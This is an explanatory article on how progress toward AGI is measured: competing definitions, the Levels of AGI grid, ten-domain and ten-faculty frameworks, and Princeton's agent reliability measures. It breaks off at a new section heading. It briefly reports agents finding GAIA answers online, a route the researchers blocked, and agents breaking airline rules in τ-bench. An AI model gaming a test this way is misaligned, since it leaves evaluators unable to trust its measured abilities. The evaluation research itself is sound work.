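# Measuring progress toward AGI by separate dimensions or by one composite score

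## What AGI means and what is measured on the way to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence that matches people in most abilities. Definitions differ on which abilities count and which people set the standard, so researchers must choose what to measure before they can judge how close a system is to AGI. Some report one composite score, while others report separate measurements, such as how many kinds of task a system can handle, how often it gets them right and how long it can work alone.

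In September 2026 two executives said that AGI had arrived, or nearly so, without specifying a measure. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios's report *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, but left the verdict to users. He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next. Three days after the release Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". As The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out,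 Nvidia made the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang may still be right, but Nvidia's financial interest is a reason to ask what test supports his claim.

Huang had accepted a test once before, on a podcast in March. The host, Lex Fridman, asked whether an AI could start a technology company and build it into one worth $1 billion, and Huang answered that AGI by that standard was already here. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, noted that few researchers would accept the standard, because building a business may not require the full range of human abilities.

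The AGI Society, a scholarly body with its own conference and journal, replied to both men on 10 September. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), it noted that neither had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and it compared Astra's published results with the tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.2% with tools on the question set Humanity's Last Exam. For the imitation game, the society could list only evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions.

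The society also raised the question of which system is being tested. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed what the society called a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. Abilities spread over several systems do not make one general system, so the proof is weaker evidence in Astra's favour than its timing suggested.

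### The main definitions

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He used it for systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that requires human intelligence. His definition emphasizes breadth, the range of tasks a system can do. It also includes physical agency, the ability to act on the material world through a robot or other machine, because much industrial and military work is manual.

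Physical ability soon dropped out of the definition. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently came up with the same term in the early 2000s, and he and the computer scientist Ben Goertzel popularised it for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world as robots kept failing to fold laundry and turn doorknobs. Slow progress therefore pushed physical ability out, although nobody had shown that it was irrelevant to general intelligence.

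Kahn quotes a fuller definition from Goertzel with two more requirements, autonomy ("autonomous self-control") and adaptation (the capacity to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when its makers built it). The roboticist Murray Shanahan later centred a definition on adaptation, requiring AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human, whatever it can do at the start.

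OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI by autonomy and economic impact, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions focus even more on the system's effects. METR's *AGI*, a short overview by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists one definition that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires world economic growth of 10%. The first was reportedly part of a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. METR itself prefers to talk about AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as experts, even when a project lasts for months.

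The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the clearest advocate of reliability, meaning how consistently a system gets things right. In 2022 he asked for "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, also drew up a list of ten concrete tasks and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

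By 2023, researchers already disagreed about whether AGI existed because they defined it differently. AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that that year's language models already were AGI, because they could discuss a wide range of topics and attempt a wide range of tasks in many languages. If AGI requires only breadth, this position is reasonable, and AGI arrived three years before the announcements of September 2026. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) replied in *Levels of AGI* that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, is not yet general in a useful sense.

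### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues, all then at Google DeepMind, reviewed nine definitions and proposed replacing a single threshold for AGI with a grid. One axis is performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, or breadth, which is the range of tasks on which the system reaches that standard. The examples below are the ones they gave in 2023.

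| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Crowdsourced human work |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
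| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None yet |

A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, even if it does far better on some. The language models of 2023 wrote short essays at the Competent level but were rated Emerging because they performed at that level on most tasks. AlphaFold beat every human scientist at predicting the shapes of proteins, but it was classified as narrow because it did only that task. On a single axis, it would be hard to say whether the language models or AlphaFold were "closer" to AGI.

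Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks that make up generality in their grid, and they declined to set the share a system must pass, though they guessed it would be very high and probably below 100%. They noted that it is easier to show that a system falls short of a level than to show that it has reached one. A critic needs only several tasks that people can typically do and the system can't, while showing success requires a broad benchmark that lets testers add new tasks, which nobody had built. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, took the critic's side in September 2026, telling Information Age that he would eat his hat if there were no trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

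Autonomy is rated separately from the grid, on a six-step scale. At the lowest step, a person does everything. At the next five, in order, the AI is a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work with human guidance, and an agent that acts alone. Higher capability "unlocks" the upper steps, in the paper's term, but people still choose which step to use and may choose a low one for safety or enjoyment. In OpenAI's charter, by contrast, "highly autonomous" describes the system itself, so a very capable model that people keep under close control is highly autonomous in the charter's sense but low on this scale.

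In the framework, physical tasks add to a system's generality but are not required, whereas learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help are. A system has to demonstrate an ability but does not have to be deployed, which rules out definitions based on profit or growth. This rule is somewhat at odds with the paper's call for benchmarks that capture performance in actual use. The paper partly concedes this when it rates the image generator DALL-E 2 Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in the hands of ordinary users, who found it hard to write good prompts.

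### The vocabulary of measurement

A *benchmark*, such as FrontierMath, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. The score depends on both the model and the *harness*, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions. On the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, for example, Astra scored 62.7% in the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

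Calling a score "human-level" requires a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The choice of group matters a great deal. Morris and colleagues compare a system's English writing only with that of adults literate and fluent in English. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety chose the "well-educated adult". A 2026 Google DeepMind paper proposed a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system could outperform the typical member of that sample and still trail the skilled adults of the grid.

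*Saturation* occurs when leading systems score so close to a benchmark's maximum that it no longer separates them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the term for the model's 98% score on FrontierMath's top tier. A later model can score at most two points higher there, even if it is much better at mathematics. Saturation is a property of the test, and there may still be harder problems of the same kind.

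*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do other things that lawyers do. Mitchell objects that a machine with the same score may have reproduced material from its training data, in which case the score doesn't show that it can do a lawyer's other work. The first version of ARC-AGI, a puzzle test that asks for the rule behind patterns of coloured squares, may have a similar problem. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, suggested in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that it might only have tested image recognition, since older language models did well on similar puzzles once someone described the grids in words.

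Some critics want more than repairs to individual tests. In *Improving AGI Evaluation*, Hawkins (2025) argues that researchers have built synthetic tasks from their intuitions about intelligence, that this approach has a poor history, and that they should instead evaluate how robustly systems execute tasks. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus complain that claims of AGI confuse benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. A claim that AGI has arrived needs evidence of real-world capability. David Rein of METR told Science News that published benchmark results reveal little about such capability, though he thought them reasonable for comparing one model with another.

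*Jaggedness* means that a system is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. Models of early 2025 could answer doctoral-level science questions yet miscount the letter r in "strawberry". That example is old, but the pattern has lasted. In September 2026 the economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and he told Roytburg that it finished after three hours of "babysitting".

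The form of the report matters because AI systems' abilities are jagged. A *profile* gives a system's results on several dimensions side by side and does not combine them. The 2026 DeepMind paper uses a profile of ten mental faculties, including memory and social cognition, and suggests that an AGI must at least match the median person on every one. A *composite index* is a single number computed from many scores, such as the percentage that Hendrycks's team calls an AGI Score. The three Astra results given earlier, 97.6, 72.6 and 57.2, average 75.8. A model that scored 75.8 on all three tests would have the same average but would be very different to work with. A high index also doesn't show what a system can do in a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at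 the top of Epoch AI's own capabilities index, met the standard the group sets for its employees.

### Six dimensions of different kinds

Together, the definitions give six things to measure: breadth, reliability, autonomy, adaptation, economic impact and physical agency. This is a working list, not an official one, and someone else could reasonably divide it differently, for instance by splitting breadth into separate mental faculties. The dimensions also overlap. Autonomy, for example, depends partly on reliability, because a system that often makes mistakes can't work alone for long.

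A more radical view is that the search for one underlying quantity is a mistake. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American. In Gopnik's account, abilities can even conflict. Young children, for example, plan badly for much the same reason that they learn fast and flexibly. Even those who reject this view have reason to measure the dimensions separately, because a system might do well on one and poorly on another.

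They also describe different things. Breadth, reliability and adaptation describe a system and its harness, and physical agency describes its body as well. Autonomy depends partly on the system and partly on how much freedom its users allow it. Economic impact also depends on the system's surroundings. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. A system able to do a job may earn nothing from it because the law reserves the job for licensed people. Under the $100 billion definition, OpenAI could also come closer to AGI by raising its prices, without making its systems more capable.

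## Measuring breadth of ability

Nobody can test every task a system might do, and Morris and colleagues left their own list open, so anyone measuring breadth has to choose a sample. The two leading frameworks do this by dividing human cognition into ten parts and testing each one. They divide it differently, though, and only one adds up the results.

### Ten domains from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al.) counts a system as AGI if it can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of such an adult's abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities.

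Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is based on about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who solve mazes quickly are also good at rotating shapes in their heads, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. CHC theory arranges these abilities in a hierarchy. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing are below it, and each broad ability contains narrow ones, such as scanning a picture for a path or a target. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give in person now follow this scheme, explicitly or implicitly.

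Hendrycks's team calls CHC the most empirically validated model of human cognition, but one team member, Kevin McGrew, helped develop the theory, and some psychologists are less confident in it. Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom published a list of challenges to it in 2019. The team's framework could still be useful if CHC is wrong in places, because it uses CHC mostly as a checklist. Whether a system can remember a phone number doesn't depend on where that ability belongs in CHC's hierarchy.

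The team adapted CHC's broad abilities into ten domains and weighted each at 10%, for a maximum AGI Score of 100%. In people, skill at solving unfamiliar problems predicts performance on many other tests. The team did not assume this holds for AI, so it gave reasoning no extra weight.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what a positive externality is | 8% | 9% |
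| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve competition-level algebra problems | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern and complete it | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Say whether two short sequences of tones are the same | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number from an earlier session | 0% | 0% |
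| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern folds into a given cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Type a letter as soon as a blue flash appears | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain consists of narrower abilities worth a few points each. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has two points for deduction, four for induction, two for theory of mind (working out what other people believe), one for planning and one for adaptation. To test induction, the team uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a visual pattern. It keeps two private sets of these puzzles and presents each set both as pictures and in words. In each format, a system gets one point if it reaches the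 human median and two if it reaches the 90th percentile.

The other tests also have pass marks, so a system can improve a lot without gaining a point. A system earns the two points for visual reasoning only if it passes every test, which includes scoring more than 80% on SPACE, a set of spatial puzzles. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), a commentary by one of the framework's co-authors and an editor, reports results on part of SPACE. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 43.8%. GPT-5 scored 70.8%, which earns no points even though it is most of the way to the human average of 88.9%.

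The pass marks also come from different human standards. For speech recognition, the limit is a measured human error rate. For each science, the pass mark is the top mark on a US Advanced Placement exam, which often puts a student around the 80th percentile or higher among test takers. For SPACE, it is a round number below the human average. A score of 100% therefore doesn't correspond to any group of people, and few well-educated adults would reach it. The team describes 100% as mastery of everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies.

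*A Definition of AGI* provides a set of task descriptions, and people are supposed to grade systems by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes the framework harder to game than a fixed benchmark. A developer can train a model on questions that resemble a public test, so the team tells graders to rephrase questions and treats most of the datasets it names as necessary but not sufficient evidence. The drawback is that two graders can reach different totals for the same model, so a difference of a few points means little unless the same people graded both systems.

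### What the scores say now

Much of the rise from GPT-4's 27% to GPT-5's 57% came from new kinds of input and output. The version of GPT-4 that the team graded could not process images or sound. GPT-5 gained ten points in the visual and auditory domains and two for working memory involving images, for a total of 12 of the 30 points. Reading, writing and mathematics contributed another ten.

These scores are now out of date. In August 2026 the framework's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published ten-domain scores for a later model. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the domains because strong ones can then make up for weak ones, and it reuses the same two sets of results.

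Some of the scores would surely be different today. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which the team tests with a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. The team names ARC-AGI-3 as a related challenge, and GPT-6 Astra has since done well on that benchmark. But GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model could not score higher there even by solving a famous open problem. The framework measures how much of an educated adult's range of abilities a system covers and gives no credit for anything beyond it.

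In October 2025 Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close nearly all the gaps, but thought long-term memory storage needed a breakthrough.

### Capability contortions

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, yet people used it for work that seems to require memory, such as editing large codebases. Hendrycks's team attributes this to a *capability contortion*, in which a strength in one area makes up for a serious weakness in another and so hides it.

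The main example is the context window, the amount of material a model can take into account at once. A user can put a whole codebase or the record of past conversations into a long window, and the model can then answer questions as if it remembered them. In the framework's terms, this is working memory. The model itself has not changed, so it can't use that material in the next session unless the user supplies it again.

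Rereading everything each time takes a lot of computation, and a very long input can overload the mechanism a model uses to pick out what matters. The team argues that rereading fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. To keep it from being scored as memory, testers must ask questions in a new session, with external tools off, and usually after the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other activity. In one test, they teach the system an invented cipher and later ask it to encrypt a message, giving only the cipher's name.

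Internet search can also act as a contortion, because a model can use it to look up many of the facts it would otherwise get wrong. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions that models answer without the internet. The framework's limit is 5%. However, a model can't find out what a particular user asked for earlier by searching public documents.

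A workaround, such as using a long context window in place of memory, matters if it fails where the real ability would not. It also matters for forecasts, because someone who mistakes a long context window for memory will think AGI is closer than it is. But people also rely on notebooks and search engines, and a user with the right answer may not care where it came from. If a workaround never failed, calling it a contortion would express little more than a preference for the human way of doing things.

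### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) is the Google DeepMind paper whose ten-part profile appeared earlier. It criticizes existing efforts, including the ten-domain framework, for leaving out parts of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. Its list of faculties draws on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models. The table shows where each faculty overlaps with the domains of Hendrycks's team.

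| Faculty | What it covers | Nearest match in the ten domains |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in sensory information | Visual and auditory processing, reading |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements or computer actions | Writing, image generation, voice |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | No separate domain |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience or teaching | Long-term memory storage |
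| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Both long-term memory domains, general knowledge |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | On-the-spot reasoning, mathematics |
| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking | Tests for invented facts, in part |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting habits, switching between tasks | Planning, adaptation, working memory |
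| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular field | On-the-spot reasoning, mathematics |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding well | Theory of mind, worth 2% |

Problem solving and social cognition are composites that combine several of the other eight faculties. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to record it for every faculty. Hendrycks's team gives speed a tenth of the total score. A fast model with poor memory could therefore look better in one framework than in the other, even if both sets of testers did their work correctly.

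Evaluation has three stages. In the first, testers give the system a broad set of tasks that isolate each faculty as far as possible. The tasks should vary in format and in difficulty for people, and they should be held out from the developer so that the system could not have been trained on them. An independent party should check the tasks and the results.

In the second stage, the representative sample of adults described earlier does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. This gives all the results a single human baseline, which the ten-domain framework lacks.

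In the third stage, testers calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty and present the ten percentiles as a profile. They also report how uncertain each percentile is, since a task may measure the wrong thing and a model may give different answers when asked the same question twice. The paper illustrates the method with three invented systems and does not score any real ones.

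Burnell and colleagues don't use an overall score. They don't explicitly say why, but their argument suggests two reasons. They expect a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do, and an overall score could hide such a weakness. They also say that researchers don't yet know how much each faculty matters for practical work, so there is no good basis for weighting them. They still combine scores within each faculty, either by simple aggregation or with a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each question, so some of the problems with an overall score remain within each faculty. For example, a good percentile for memory could hide an inability to remember planned actions.

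Burnell and colleagues say that a system that beats the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but very few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only about one person in a thousand would be. They are related, so the real share is higher, but it is still well below half, and an ordinary person would not meet the standard.

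The two frameworks also treat workarounds differently. Burnell and colleagues want to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, and to judge memory by how well the system keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism. An assistant that saves notes between conversations could thus earn a high percentile for memory. They acknowledge that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can look up the answers. They require, at a minimum, that the people in the baseline get the same tools. This makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

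### Abilities without good tests

Existing tests don't yet cover the whole DeepMind profile. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in the tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Good tests exist for some other faculties, but many are fully public, so models may have seen the answers in training. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, which announced the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) added executive functions to the list of gaps and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of all five faculties.

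Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, collected the 37 benchmarks that developers reported when they launched GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used an existing scheme that sorts human mental functions into three groups: those AI has largely mastered, those where it has made partial progress and those that researchers have rarely explored in AI. Almost none of the benchmarks tested anything in the third group, which includes self-reflection, social reasoning, cognitive flexibility and lifelong learning. The clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to discover unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, where a model helps customers.

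GPT-5.2 did the sorting. Mineault and colleagues repeated it 50 times, which checks its consistency but not its accuracy. Their scheme also puts attention in the middle group, so the survey doesn't support DeepMind's claim about that faculty. The survey includes only the tests developers chose to report, which may cover a narrower range than the tests researchers have built. Those choices still matter because developers improve their models against the tests they use. Mineault and colleagues think this is one reason AI is jagged, with abilities advancing where training data is plentiful and success is clearly measured, and stalling where data is scarce and success is hard to measure.

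Mineault and colleagues also give an example of what a missing test might catch. They asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web page with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models could write the code for a working board, but they often set up illegal positions. In further sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the researchers pointed out the failures. The model kept using the same method, although it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions. The researchers interpret this as a failure of metacognition, because the model did not recognise its weakness and work around it. This is one anecdote, and later models may not make the mistake. But a coding benchmark would only have marked the task as failed, without showing whether the problem was in programming, chess or self-monitoring.

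### Whether human categories fit machines

Both frameworks assume that a machine's abilities can be sensibly divided into human categories. The objection is that these categories come from studies of people and may not apply to a machine that is built very differently. CHC's categories in particular are based on which test scores rise and fall together in people, and that pattern could be different in AI systems.

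Some results in the frameworks support the objection. GPT-4 got no credit for recognising letters although it wrote good essays, a combination that would be odd in a person. Language models receive text in chunks called tokens, which often contain several letters, so they have no direct access to the individual letters needed to answer a spelling question. According to Khoja and Hiscott, top models also score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when given a description in words than when given the picture. An engineer found that enlarging the puzzles in the ARC-AGI test, without changing their logic, caused a large drop in models' performance. Both results fit Hernández-Orallo's suspicion that such puzzles may test a machine's visual perception more than its reasoning.

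Burnell and colleagues accept much of this. They think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI, and they note that some machines already have abilities people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings with laser ranging. They added direct perception of text to their list even though people have no exact equivalent. They reply that the list is a practical starting point, which they expect to revise, and that it describes what a system can accomplish without assuming how the system does it. People are also the natural reference point if the question is whether a machine matches people.

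That is a good answer for deciding whether a system has reached AGI. If most adults can learn a procedure on Monday and use it on Friday, a system that can't is less general than they are, however its memory works. The answer is weaker for explaining or predicting a system's failures, because that requires a low reasoning score to result from poor reasoning and not from poor vision. Burnell and colleagues list this problem among their sources of uncertainty and say researchers still have to show how scores on each faculty relate to performance in real tasks. Until someone does, a low percentile for attention would show that a system falls short of human generality, but not which jobs it would do badly.

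## Measuring reliability

A breadth score shows which tasks a system can do. Someone who gives the system the same job every day also needs to know whether it will succeed next time, whether rewording the request will make it fail, and how bad its mistakes are. Average accuracy, the share of attempts that succeed, doesn't show any of this.

### Two agents that are right 90% of the time

An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking, as well as answer questions. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of attempts at a large set of tasks. One, the erratic agent, has a 90% chance of success on every task, and each attempt is independent of the others. The other, the steady agent, always succeeds on the same 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

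If each agent does the same randomly drawn task eight times, the erratic agent gets all eight right with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The steady agent gets all eight right whenever it can do the task, so its probability is 90%.

*Outcome consistency* measures this difference. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task counts as 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and as 0 if it succeeds half the time. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 and the steady agent scores 1.

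| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Eight successes in eight tries at one random task | 43% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight tries at one random task | Almost 100% | 90% |
| One success each on eight different random tasks | 43% | 43% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

Suppose two agents have the same average success rate, but when they retry a task, the steady agent always gets the same result and the erratic agent's result varies. The erratic agent can be the better choice if someone can recognise a correct result, because it can keep trying until it gets one, whereas retrying never helps the steady agent. On eight different tasks with one try at each, the two are equally likely to make no mistakes. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k tries at a task succeeds and pass^k for the chance that all k do. A developer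 who reports only pass@k makes an erratic agent look very good.

The steady agent's owner can find the tasks it fails and give them to someone else, but a user whose work consists of those tasks gets nothing from it. According to the economist Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the main obstacle to adopting AI is that users care about reliability on their own task but usually see only average quality. Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with equal numbers of safe 2-metre spans and dangerous 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A benchmark that counts every span once therefore understates the risk. Sampling tasks as often as users meet them would remove this bias, but the average still wouldn't show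 a particular user where the long spans are.

Requiring a higher success rate doesn't solve the problem either. Time horizons at 80% success, for example, are stricter than those at 50%, but neither shows whether an agent is erratic or steady.

### Twelve measures from Princeton

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how engineers judge reliability in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They found four recurring concerns, which they turned into twelve measures. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

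| Concern | Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | e⁻ᵛ, where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
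| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompts | The same ratio when instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a random success had higher stated confidence than a random failure |
| | Brier score | 1 − the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success, 0 for failure |
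| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 − the average severity of violations, over tasks that had any |

An agent can be well calibrated without its confidence discriminating between successes and failures. If it reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so it alone serves as the overall predictability score. The consistency and robustness scores each average their own measures, with the two action measures sharing one weight. Overall reliability is the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability.

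The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to customers and changes their bookings. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

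Each agent did every task five times. The team also reworded each task in five ways, set a 20% chance of a fault on each tool call, and changed details such as field names and date formats. After each task, it asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The team used another model, GPT-4o, to judge from the records whether the agent had broken any rules.

With only five runs per task, chance makes agents look more consistent than they are. The erratic agent above would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, and an agent whose results were all coin tosses would average 0.2 instead of 0.

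### How much reliability has risen

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages results over the two benchmarks. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

Successive OpenAI models show a similar difference. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3% and a reliability of 0.81. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.89, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. The tracker also reports that neither GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor on GAIA.

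Reliability lags accuracy by less than their respective gains of 18 and 63 points suggest, because the two scales have different practical floors. The weakest agent failed five tasks in six but still scored 0.69 for reliability, partly because it failed the same tasks repeatedly. It is fairer to compare how far each measure falls short of a perfect score. Between the worst and best results, that shortfall shrank by 76% for accuracy and 58% for reliability.

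Predictability accounts for more than three-quarters of the difference in overall reliability between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring agents. It rises from 0.43 to 0.84, while consistency rises from 0.72 to 0.82 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.94.

Predictability includes calibration, which is how well a model estimates its overall success rate, and discrimination, which is how well it picks out the tasks it will fail. Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, but discrimination has not improved much on GAIA and has sometimes got worse. Most agents cope well with broken tools and changed formats, but many still make mistakes when instructions are reworded. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

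These figures come from the final version of the study. The first version covered 14 models, stopped at January 2026, and used a faulty formula for outcome consistency that gave a task zero unless all five runs had the same result. The team has since corrected the formula, which now gives scores from 0.55 to 0.87, and blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including copies on the web. The main finding still holds after these changes, but the tracker doesn't yet cover GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026.

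### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations and subtracting the result from 1. A violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They keep this score out of overall reliability because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would score 0.99, and including that score would raise the overall figure.

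For example, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of τ-bench tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, but its safety score is still 0.96. If the team had included safety as a fourth equal part of the average, GPT-5.5's overall reliability would have risen from 0.89 to 0.90. An airline would probably not rate the model as more reliable because of this safety record, particularly since the most common violation across models was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

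Reporting safety separately solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. An agent that makes a minor error in 4% of tasks and one that makes a grave error in 1% both score 0.99. The team therefore also breaks violations down by severity and recommends treating safety as a condition for deployment.

Rare failures are also hard to find with so few tasks. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 attempts. An agent that failed catastrophically in 2% of attempts would still have about a 7% chance of completing all 130 without a catastrophic failure. Aviation's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and no test of this size could come close to showing that an agent is that reliable.

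### Humanity's First Exam

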